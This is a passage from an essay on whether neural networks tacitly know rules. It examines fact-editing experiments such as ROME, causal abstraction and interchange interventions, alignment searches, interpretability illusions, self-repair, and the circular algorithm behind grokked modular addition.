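Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL and into GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column gives the percentage in which the true answer had the higher probability for a similar subject that the edit should not have affected.

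| | False answer, edited prompt | False answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |

For example, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit.

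Budding argues that if a network had memorised each prompt separately, changing its answer to one prompt would not change its answers to the others. An edit that changes the answers to all the paraphrases, and to nothing else, seems to act on a causal common factor. She adds that a fully systematic network would score 100% on both paraphrases and similar subjects. That standard is too demanding for similar subjects, because GPT-2 XL scored only 78.1% before editing, and the edit lowered its score by less than three points. The paraphrase scores overstate the edits' success, because the false answer only had to be more probable than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts but 62.7 on the paraphrases.

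### Edits that create a common cause

An edit can also create a common cause where there was none. Suppose an engineer fits List with a device that detects an initial B and changes the first sound to *p*, whatever List's own mechanisms produce. All 25 strings that begin with B now change together, and the other 100 stay the same. The edit is perfect by the table's standards, even though List has always had a separate mechanism for each string.

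A rank-one edit may work much like this device. It responds to the subject's key, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the paraphrases in these tests always keep the subject's exact wording. So g(k) should be close to 1 for every paraphrase, and the edit inserts the new value each time, however the model arrived at its answers before the edit.

Hase and colleagues found evidence that edits override what a model has stored elsewhere. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. If an edit worked by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact. But at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in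 how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which tracing also adds, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

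Researchers may have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, and yet be able to change that concept by editing another part. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) still lists this among the ways neural networks defy intuition. Conversely, researchers at the University of Toronto traced the grammatical number of determiners (words such as "this" and "these") to just two neurons, but editing neurons they had found this way shifted the model's probabilities without changing its choices.

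Budding takes the result to mean that causal tracing might not reliably find common factors, perhaps because they extend over several layers. Hase and colleagues instead think that tracing does reveal where a model carries a fact, and that editing shows where best to intervene, which is a separate question. Their interpretation is worse for Budding, whose argument relies mainly on what the edits did.

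Some of her evidence withstands this objection. Meng and colleagues chose v\* to work with one wording of the prompt, and it also worked with others, so whatever uses the value in later layers must treat those wordings alike. Tracing is also less open to the objection, because it restores an activation that the model itself computed. A more direct test would look for weights that are necessary for several wordings of one fact that use different names for its subject.

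In her November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding looks more closely at what makes an intervention good evidence. She uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation to set out criteria for when "surgical" interventions identify causal common factors, and then assesses two methods from the technical literature. She finds the evidence of tacit knowledge from at least one of them convincing, though still preliminary.

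### Ripple effects

Budding described a harder test in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in her university's newspaper, Cursor. The test is whether a model edited to place Paris in Italy also treats the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower as Italian. Researchers call such consequences of an edit *ripple effects*.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for several kinds of ripple effects. They counted only edits that had changed the targeted fact in the model and questions that the model could answer before the edit. The examples below concern an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The first score is the lowest for any model and method, and the others are averages for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

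| What the question tests | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | at least 86.8% |
| A logical consequence | Who are the new sibling's siblings? | 26.5% |
| A fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 37.9% |
| A description of the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
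| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

The result for other names is good news for Budding, because the edit spreads even when the wording of the subject changes. (The test is easier when the names share a word, as they do here.)

How much the failures matter depends on which rule we mean. A model might store the fact that the Louvre is in France separately from the fact that Paris is. Changing the stored country of Paris to Italy would then not change the model's answers about the Louvre, but a single cause could still produce its answers to every prompt about Paris. In that case, the model would tacitly know both facts, but not the general rule that a building is in the same country as its city.

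The edits themselves may also be to blame. Cohen and colleagues also tested the language model LLaMA with its weights unchanged, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average this way than after a ROME edit, so it could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in its prompt. People also draw conclusions from what they are told, and nobody would expect them to do as well if a surgeon had put the new fact into their brains.

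Later studies have not settled the matter. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the most challenging kind of ripple effect. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to make edits spread, warns that models can answer some of the test questions by copying the edited fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with 100 edits on several newer models, including versions of LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. The scores cover only the edits that succeeded, and that number ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the condition, so the scores cannot be safely compared.

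### Subjects and relations

Even perfect scores on paraphrases would leave out what makes Evans's language interesting. A fact that has one cause and many wordings is like one axiom of the list theory with many spellings. In Evans's language, every name also combines with every predicate. We can arrange facts in a similar grid, with a row for each subject and a column for each relation:

| | Capital | Currency | Language |
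|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | euro | French |
| Japan | Tokyo | yen | Japanese |
| Brazil | Brasília | real | Portuguese |

Someone who understands aG and bF can work out what aF means, but nobody can work out Japan's currency from Japan's capital and France's currency. A model therefore has to learn each entry separately, but it can use the same processes to retrieve different entries. A single state might make available everything the model has stored about Japan, and a single mechanism might pick out the capital of any country.

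To test for this, an experimenter could replace the state for France with the state for Japan. The answers in France's row should then all change to Tokyo, yen and Japanese. Replacing the mechanism for capitals with the one for currencies should change the first column to euro, yen and real. In a model with a separate cause for each entry, no single replacement would change a whole row or column.

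Rank-one edits are not a test of this kind. They are meant to change one entry and leave the rest of its row and column alone, which would be possible if the facts were stored as a list. In practice they disturb the row, as the low score for Prince's mother suggests. The formula for the edit helps to explain why. The key k\* depends on the subject and not on the relation, so the edit inserts the new value for any question about Prince. The disturbance may therefore come from the design of the edit and not from how the model had organised its facts.

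Work on *linear relation decoding* comes closer to a test of columns. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, take a subject's vector s from one of the model's intermediate layers, and use it to predict the vector from which the model reads its answer:

answer ≈ βWs + b

Here β is a scaling factor, and W and b depend on the relation but are the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues estimate W and b from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in s would affect the answer, and then test them on new subjects. In GPT-J, the method reproduced the first token of the model's own answer more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. It did badly on others, such as the CEOs of companies. It also did much worse with vectors taken from the embedding layer, which suggests that the model adds most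 of its stored information about a subject in later layers. This is another reason not to rely too much on closeness between embeddings.

The single W for a whole column is the researchers' summary of what many layers do. It may not match any one part of the model, so it may not be a common mechanism. Hernandez and colleagues also used W to calculate how to change s so that the model would give a different answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They report that such changes can control the model's output. But they changed the subject's vector, and testing the column would require changing whatever handles the relation.

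The relation may also matter less than it seems. In OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model, linear decoding matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, predicted much of this variation without using the relations. They estimated what the model was ready to output about each subject after the neutral words "is known for", and checked how highly the answer to the real question ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of linear decoding. A model may thus have a country's capital ready as soon as it has processed the country's name. This supports a common state for each row more than a common mechanism for each column. Some of the successes were also easy to achieve, because when the question was which university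 someone had attended, the model's answer began with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people.

Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 theoretical result by Marconato and colleagues that limits how far linear decoding can address Quine's problem. Under suitable conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every next token, a relation is linear in both or in neither. Linearity then could not show which of two models with the same behaviour has a common mechanism for capitals. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the weights that the models use to name capitals.

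## Whether interventions can show which rule a network uses

We can turn the mirror constraint into a prediction about interventions. If a single state causes the first sound of every string that begins with D, then copying that state into the network as it reads BAM should change the first sound to *d* and leave the other two unchanged. The same should hold for every other string and every other rule. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* test such predictions. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a complex system if it correctly predicts what interventions do to that system. Researchers disagree about how much passing these tests proves about a network.

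### Swapping one variable at a time

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values they can take, and mechanisms that compute each variable's value from other variables. A high-level causal model of Syst, the rule-based reader, has three input variables for the letters, three intermediate variables for the first, middle and last sounds, and an output. Each sound depends only on the letter in its position, and the output is the three sounds in order. A neural network is also a causal model, but a much larger one whose variables are its activations.

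An *alignment* assigns each high-level variable to a site in the network, made up of one or more units, and specifies which activations at that site count as each value of the variable. For example, the first sound might correspond to two units in the second layer, with activations (2, 0) counting as *b* and (0, 2) as *d*.

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source, such as BAM and DEN. The experimenter runs the network on DEN and records the activations at the site for the first sound, then runs it on BAM with the recorded activations substituted there. In the high-level model, the matching change sets the first sound to *d* and leaves the others unchanged, so the predicted output is /dæm/. A network organised like Syst will also output /dæm/, although neither input was DAM.

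The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network's output matches the high-level model's:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ [network(b, s, V) = model(b, s, V)]

The sum covers every base b, source s and variable V that the experimenter tests, and N is the number of these combinations. The square bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are the same and as 0 if they differ. (Experimenters can also swap several variables at once, each from a different source.)

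The 125 strings allow 125 × 125 × 3 = 46,875 swaps of a single variable. In one fifth of these, the source and the base have the same letter in that position, so the output should not change. Each of the other 37,500 swaps should change exactly one sound. Syst gets every swap right. Swapping at a site that has no effect on the output would still give the right result in 9,375 cases, so the baseline is 20%, not zero.

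List has one hidden unit for each string, and it does badly when we swap these units. Replacing the whole hidden layer turns BAM's unit off and DEN's unit on, so List produces the pronunciation of DEN. This matches the prediction only when the two strings already agree in the other two positions, which happens 4% of the time. Replacing only DEN's unit leaves both units on, and List activates the pronunciations of both strings at once. Replacing only BAM's unit turns it off, and List produces no pronunciation. No choice of units produces /dæm/, because neither input turns on the unit for DAM.

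If we swap at the input, replacing the initial B of BAM with the initial D of DEN, List receives DAM and looks it up. All 46,875 swaps of this kind succeed, but they show only that List pronounces every string correctly, which we already knew. Replacing one sound at the output also works for any reader. The test can therefore be informative only at sites between the input and the output.

The site of an intervention matters in real networks too. In the *indirect object identification* task, a language model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John had lunch, John handed the bill to". Researchers have proposed that GPT-2 does this by finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.5% for swaps at the attention heads that copy the name, just before the output, but only 64.5% for swaps at the earlier heads that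 help suppress the repeated name. Testing only the later heads would have made the proposed algorithm seem almost perfect.

### Searching for the variables

In a distributed network, the right site may not be any set of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

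h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and its answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It answers correctly for all four inputs.

Suppose that in the base p is false and q is true, while in the source both are true. If h₁ corresponded to p, copying it from the source should make the answer "true". But the source has h₁ = 0.60 and the base has h₂ = 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". This happens because both units depend on both inputs. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates the inputs: 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ is equal to p, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ is equal to q. If we copy the value of the first combination from the source into the base and convert back to units, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

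*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer and the number of dimensions to give each variable. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Rotate the activations for the base and the source, swap the chosen dimensions, and rotate back.
2. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction.
3. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.

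The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" otherwise, as in (A, B, C, C). Their high-level model first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, the search found an alignment with 100% accuracy on the swaps used to train it, while the best alignment with whole units reached only 73%. Another high-level model stores the first object and does everything else in the last step. It also gives the right answer for every input, but it never scored much above the 50% expected from guessing, so the test can rule out an algorithm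 that computes the right function.

A further check can help distinguish a rule from a list by testing whether an apparent representation of a relation also contains the identities of the items related. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. They found what looked like a representation of whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second search split it almost perfectly into one representation of each word, so the model had stored the pair of words at that site, and a later step could have looked up each pair separately. In the equality network, the same check did not find the identity of the first object in the representation of a match, so that network seems to have stored that two objects matched without storing which ones.

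### How a list can pass

Allowing rotations makes hidden variables easier to find, but it also lets List pass the test. List's output unit for an initial *b* sums the 25 hidden units for strings that begin with B, and its unit for *d* does the same for D. For each initial letter, there is a direction that gives equal weight to its 25 units. If we swap only along these directions, copying from DEN into BAM subtracts 0.04 from each B unit and adds 0.04 to each D unit.

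The total for *b* then falls from 1 to 1 − 25 × 0.04 = 0, and the total for *d* rises from 0 to 1. The middle and last sounds stay the same because each draws on five of the B units and five of the D units, so the changes cancel. List therefore pronounces /dæm/. The same method works for the other two positions, so List scores 100% on the 46,875 swaps.

This amounts to swapping output sounds one step early. It leaves List in a state that no string produces, with some units at −0.04 although they can never be negative when List reads normally. We could therefore require swaps to leave the network in a state it can reach without intervention. Deleting hidden units one at a time, or decomposing the weights, could also reveal List's separate mechanisms. The mirror constraint predicts a perfect score, but List shows that a network can score perfectly without satisfying the constraint.

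Even the requirement about natural states fails if alignments need not be rotations. Suppose a map turns the state in which only BAM's unit is on into the triple (*b*, *æ*, *m*), and likewise turns each of the other 124 states into a triple. Replacing *b* with *d* gives (*d*, *æ*, *m*), and applying the map in reverse turns on DAM's unit. List then pronounces /dæm/ from a natural state, although the map, not List, took the strings apart and recombined them.

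*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks usually meet these conditions, at least approximately.

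Their experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They searched language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for a variable that records the order of names in the Mary-and-John task. Complicated non-linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. This suggests that linear maps track something real, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition.

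Linear maps can also give misleading results. When Geiger and colleagues searched untrained networks for the equality algorithm, they could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but they could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A wide enough random network contains many accidental mechanisms that a search can exploit. Researchers therefore need to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size to see how much of the score comes from the search itself.

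### Many explanations of one network

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to check groups of units exhaustively. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to align them with the network at 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

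They also worked in the other direction, first looking for *circuits*, parts of the network that do the task on their own, and then interpreting the units in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

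Some of this variety is harmless. Two circuits may differ only in whether they include a unit that has no effect, and a network may compute the same thing twice. The mirror constraint also allows a system to know two sets of rules. But if two algorithms with different intermediate steps both fit perfectly, the test does not show which one the network uses, and that was Quine's original question.

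Large models may have fewer explanations, because they must use the same units for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues found fewer when they trained a network on several functions at once, though the number stopped falling after four functions. Results for language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts but the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

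*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) adds that the circuits researchers find depend on seven defensible choices in the analysis. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the disagreement between analyses was about more than which of several equivalent parts to name.

### Dormant directions

A swap can also succeed by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

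0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but always stays at zero.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally also changes the output to 5. This swap changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. Because the swapped direction includes both units, that difference also changes the second unit, which is normally 0 but does affect the output.

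Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in GPT-2. In the Mary-and-John task, swapping activations along a direction they found in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, though replacing the whole MLP's activations did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the vector that passes from layer to layer kept most of its effect after the same treatment. They also showed that such swaps are roughly equivalent to rank-one edits of the weights, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing did not locate them.

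Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this treatment would also rule out good directions. In the copying network, it would reduce the effect of swapping the third unit to a fifth, so the output would rise from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that swaps along the suspect direction in GPT-2 had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2%, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had preferred to measure the change in the model's preference, because several components may each contribute part of an answer.

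Wu and colleagues are right that the treatment is not a reliable test, and that low accuracy should have been a warning. They add that dormant directions are simply facts about how networks work, but this is less helpful here because the Evans–Davies criterion concerns the causes of the transitions a system actually makes. The second unit could carry the number, but it plays no part when the network copies one. A successful swap therefore needs supporting evidence that the network uses the same route when nobody intervenes.

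### Rocks, walls and generalisation

Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every *finite automaton*, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. A traffic light goes from red to green to amber. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its state at each moment however we like. If we call its state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green" and its state a minute after that "amber", the rock has implemented the same automaton as the traffic light.

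A natural reply is that the rock would not respond correctly if someone pressed the pedestrian button. David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a system implements a computation only if it has parts that correspond to those of the computation and are causally related in the same way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the rejoinder that even relations about what would happen under other conditions can be matched if we can define the states however we like. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that relabelling a wall's molecular motions does not make the wall give independent outputs for different inputs. Requiring independent outputs excludes walls but not List, which gives 125 different outputs.

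Interchange interventions test a great many counterfactuals, but the result from Sutter and colleagues shows that these tests are not enough to show which rule a network uses if the alignment is unrestricted. Similarly, saying how parts of an inner state correspond to separate rules excludes Balcarras's relabelled relation N\* only if we also restrict what counts as a correspondence.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones, but are not very troubled by it. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and are willing to make that class as wide as possible, because we could in principle use even a bizarre map to control the network in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this weak sense explains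 its behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested cases.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs match, one of shapes and one of faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found some support for this approach in language models. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly by checking whether the model contained the variables of an algorithm. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this worked better than using internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

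Testing a map on new inputs also helps to reveal when the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation. With Syst, an alignment found from five suitable strings covers all 125, because those five contain every letter in every position. The non-linear map for List needs a separate entry for each string, so a map built from 100 strings does not cover the other 25. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, non-linear maps likewise scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training set.

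List can still pass this check, because the rotation it needs works for all 125 strings. An experimenter could calculate that rotation from List's output weights without testing any strings. On the Evans–Davies account, an alignment's success on new inputs is also only evidence of a common cause and does not constitute one.

### Rules that the test misses

The test can also miss a rule that a network uses. Suppose Syst has a spare mechanism for initial B that starts working only when the main one breaks. Deleting the main mechanism then leaves the readings unchanged, and an experimenter might conclude that it played no role, although it helped cause all 25 readings before it was deleted.

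Language models seem to have such backups. In the Mary-and-John task, certain attention heads in GPT-2 begin to copy the name when researchers disable the heads that usually do so. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increases the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

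Some of this may not be repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that in many cases a second component was already counteracting the first before any damage. Removing the first also weakens the second's opposing effect, so the output falls less than expected even though nothing has taken over. The second component is one of the causes of the normal output, unlike a backup that is inactive until something breaks.

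Interchange interventions may be less prone to this problem than deletion because they replace one ordinary value with another, which need not make a component look broken. But Makelov and colleagues note that a backup might respond to a changed value too. The same information may also exist in two places, so that changing one copy has little effect.

An intervention can also miss a variable that shares units with another. If a unit helps to represent both the first sound and the last, replacing its activation changes both, and the swap fails even though the network may have a separate direction for each sound. Rotations were meant to solve this problem, and they did in the equality network. But some variables may not lie along fixed directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred and the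 magnitude stores its position. A linear search could miss such a code, but a search flexible enough to find any code can also find one that the network does not use.

A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a search for the carried digit in addition succeeded in 1.6% of new cases for one version of a model and 12.5% for another. Perhaps neither version has a single state for the carry, or perhaps the state lies at a site or in a form that the search did not cover.

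### What a score below 100% means

Davies's criterion is all-or-nothing, so a single failed swap at the right site shows that a network does not tacitly know the rule. Few networks trained on complex tasks would meet this criterion. Even the small network for "p and q" gets only 30 of its 32 single-variable swaps right if we align p and q with its hidden units, and it reaches 100% only after the rotation.

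Schröder complained that the strict criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Interchange intervention accuracy provides the graded measure that this criterion lacks. Geiger and colleagues take a score of 90%, for example, to mean that the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the network to that degree. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the higher the score, the more justified we are in reasoning about the simple model instead of the network.

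But an average score can hide which rules a network tacitly knows. In one hypothetical reader, every swap of the first or middle sound works, but swaps of the last sound never have any effect. It scores 100%, 100% and 20% on the three variables, an average of 73.3%. In a second reader, a third of the swaps that should change a sound fail, spread evenly over all the letters, and the average is also 73.3%. If the scores reflect how the readers normally work, the first tacitly knows ten of the fifteen rules exactly, whereas the second does not strictly know any of them. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each rule separately and leave out swaps that should change nothing.

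A middling score may also mean that a network uses different algorithms for different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of what looks like one task can depend on different circuits, and that a single circuit covering all of them can still appear faithful. In such cases, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the inputs among several high-level models, so that each reaches a chosen accuracy on its own share. This fits the Evans–Davies account well, because a system may know some rules and not others. But researchers must limit the number of divisions, because with 125 every string could have its own model and the result would be a list.

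Any cut-off for "knows the rule" is also partly a matter of choice. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined 30 small networks that all performed the same task perfectly, and counted how many units an experimenter had to swap to control the answer at least 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The interventions revealed differences that behaviour did not, but the count depends on the choice of 90%. One network's count fell from four to three during training because its best set of three units reached 90% control, while its answers remained perfect.

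Geiger, Harding and Icard raise a harder question about exceptions. Suppose a network works almost exactly like the equality model, except that one pair of different objects puts it in the state that normally stands for a match, so it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated model with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and strictly speaking the network implements that model. Yet it seems natural to say that the network follows the simpler rule and has misrepresented one pair.

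They suggest that the simpler model may deserve priority if it predicts new cases better, or if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. This resembles Chomsky's treatment of errors as failures of performance, and likewise needs independent evidence. For instance, if the network stopped confusing the two objects after further training on other pairs, that would be some evidence that it had the rule all along and had misapplied it.

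## Rules and heuristics in networks that do arithmetic

Arithmetic suits these tests because its rules are exact and an experimenter can often check every case. One much-studied task is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The numbers from 0 to 112 make 113² = 12,769 pairs, and a network could in principle answer from a table with a separate entry for each, as List does.

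### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the others. They then worked out its method from its weights and activations. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. A clock face with 0 in place of 12 shows how this works for 9 + 5:

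1. Each number becomes an angle. A step on the clock is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. The network combines these values using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The angles add up to 420°, but a full turn makes no difference to a cosine or sine, so the network never has to divide by 12.
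3. Every possible answer gets a score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The number 2 is at 60°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could make one of them win. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. On these circles, counting from 0 to 113 takes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 full turns instead of one. The total score of an answer c is roughly

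α₁₄ cos(2π · 14(a + b − c)/113) + … + α₅₂ cos(2π · 52(a + b − c)/113)

where the α's are the weights of the five circles. The right answer gets the highest possible score on every circle, while a wrong answer that does well on one circle does badly on others. If the circles had equal weight, 13 would score 5 for 55 + 71, and its neighbours 12 and 14 would each score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with only one of the frequencies, and replacing their activations with the formulas' values did not affect accuracy.

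### From memorised pairs to a general circuit

Early in training, before it used this method, the network got all the training pairs right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose sharply after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track what was happening inside the network. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when they keep only the five frequencies in its output. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training pairs when they remove only those frequencies. If the network is answering from memory, removing them should make little difference.

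For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training error, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose although the network's ordinary performance barely changed, because the network was starting to rely on the circles for answers it already got right. The memorised solution then faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only at this stage.

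The network answered the training pairs correctly throughout, so those answers alone would not have revealed any of this. The general circuit was largely in place while the network still did badly on new pairs. So a network, like a tired speaker, can apparently have the mechanism for a rule and still fail to conform to it because something else interferes.

The change seems to depend on *weight decay*, a part of training that penalises large weights. Weight decay favours the circuit because it gives the same answers as the memorised solution but uses smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this account of two competing circuits also predicted new effects, which experiments confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution goes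 back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the early stage differently for a similar kind of network. On its account, the network already has a messy version of the circular code, and weight decay later removes the stray frequencies. If so, the network was never simply storing a list of answers, even when it failed on new pairs.

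### Which addition rule the circuit contains

The same five frequencies help to cause all 12,769 of the circuit's answers, whereas each answer in a table has its own cause. The network is therefore much more like Syst than List. But the mirror constraint requires a match with a particular set of rules, and several different sets of rules give the same answers.

The textbook rule is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. The derivation for 55 + 71 reaches 126 and then subtracts 113 to get 13, whereas the derivation for 5 + 8 reaches 13 without subtracting. A network organised this way would have different inner states for 126 and 13, and a subtraction mechanism that helped cause the 6,328 answers that require subtraction. The circuit has neither, because 126 steps and 13 steps around a circle end at the same point.

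Another statement defines addition by counting, using two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is one more than a + b. The derivation for 55 + 71 applies the second rule 71 times. The network has one layer and does the same amount of computation to add 1 as to add 71, so this statement matches it no better.

The rule that fits has an unfamiliar form:

- Each number has a certain position on each of five circles.
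- The position of a sum is the result of turning by the first number and then by the second.
- The answer is the number whose positions match best across the five circles.

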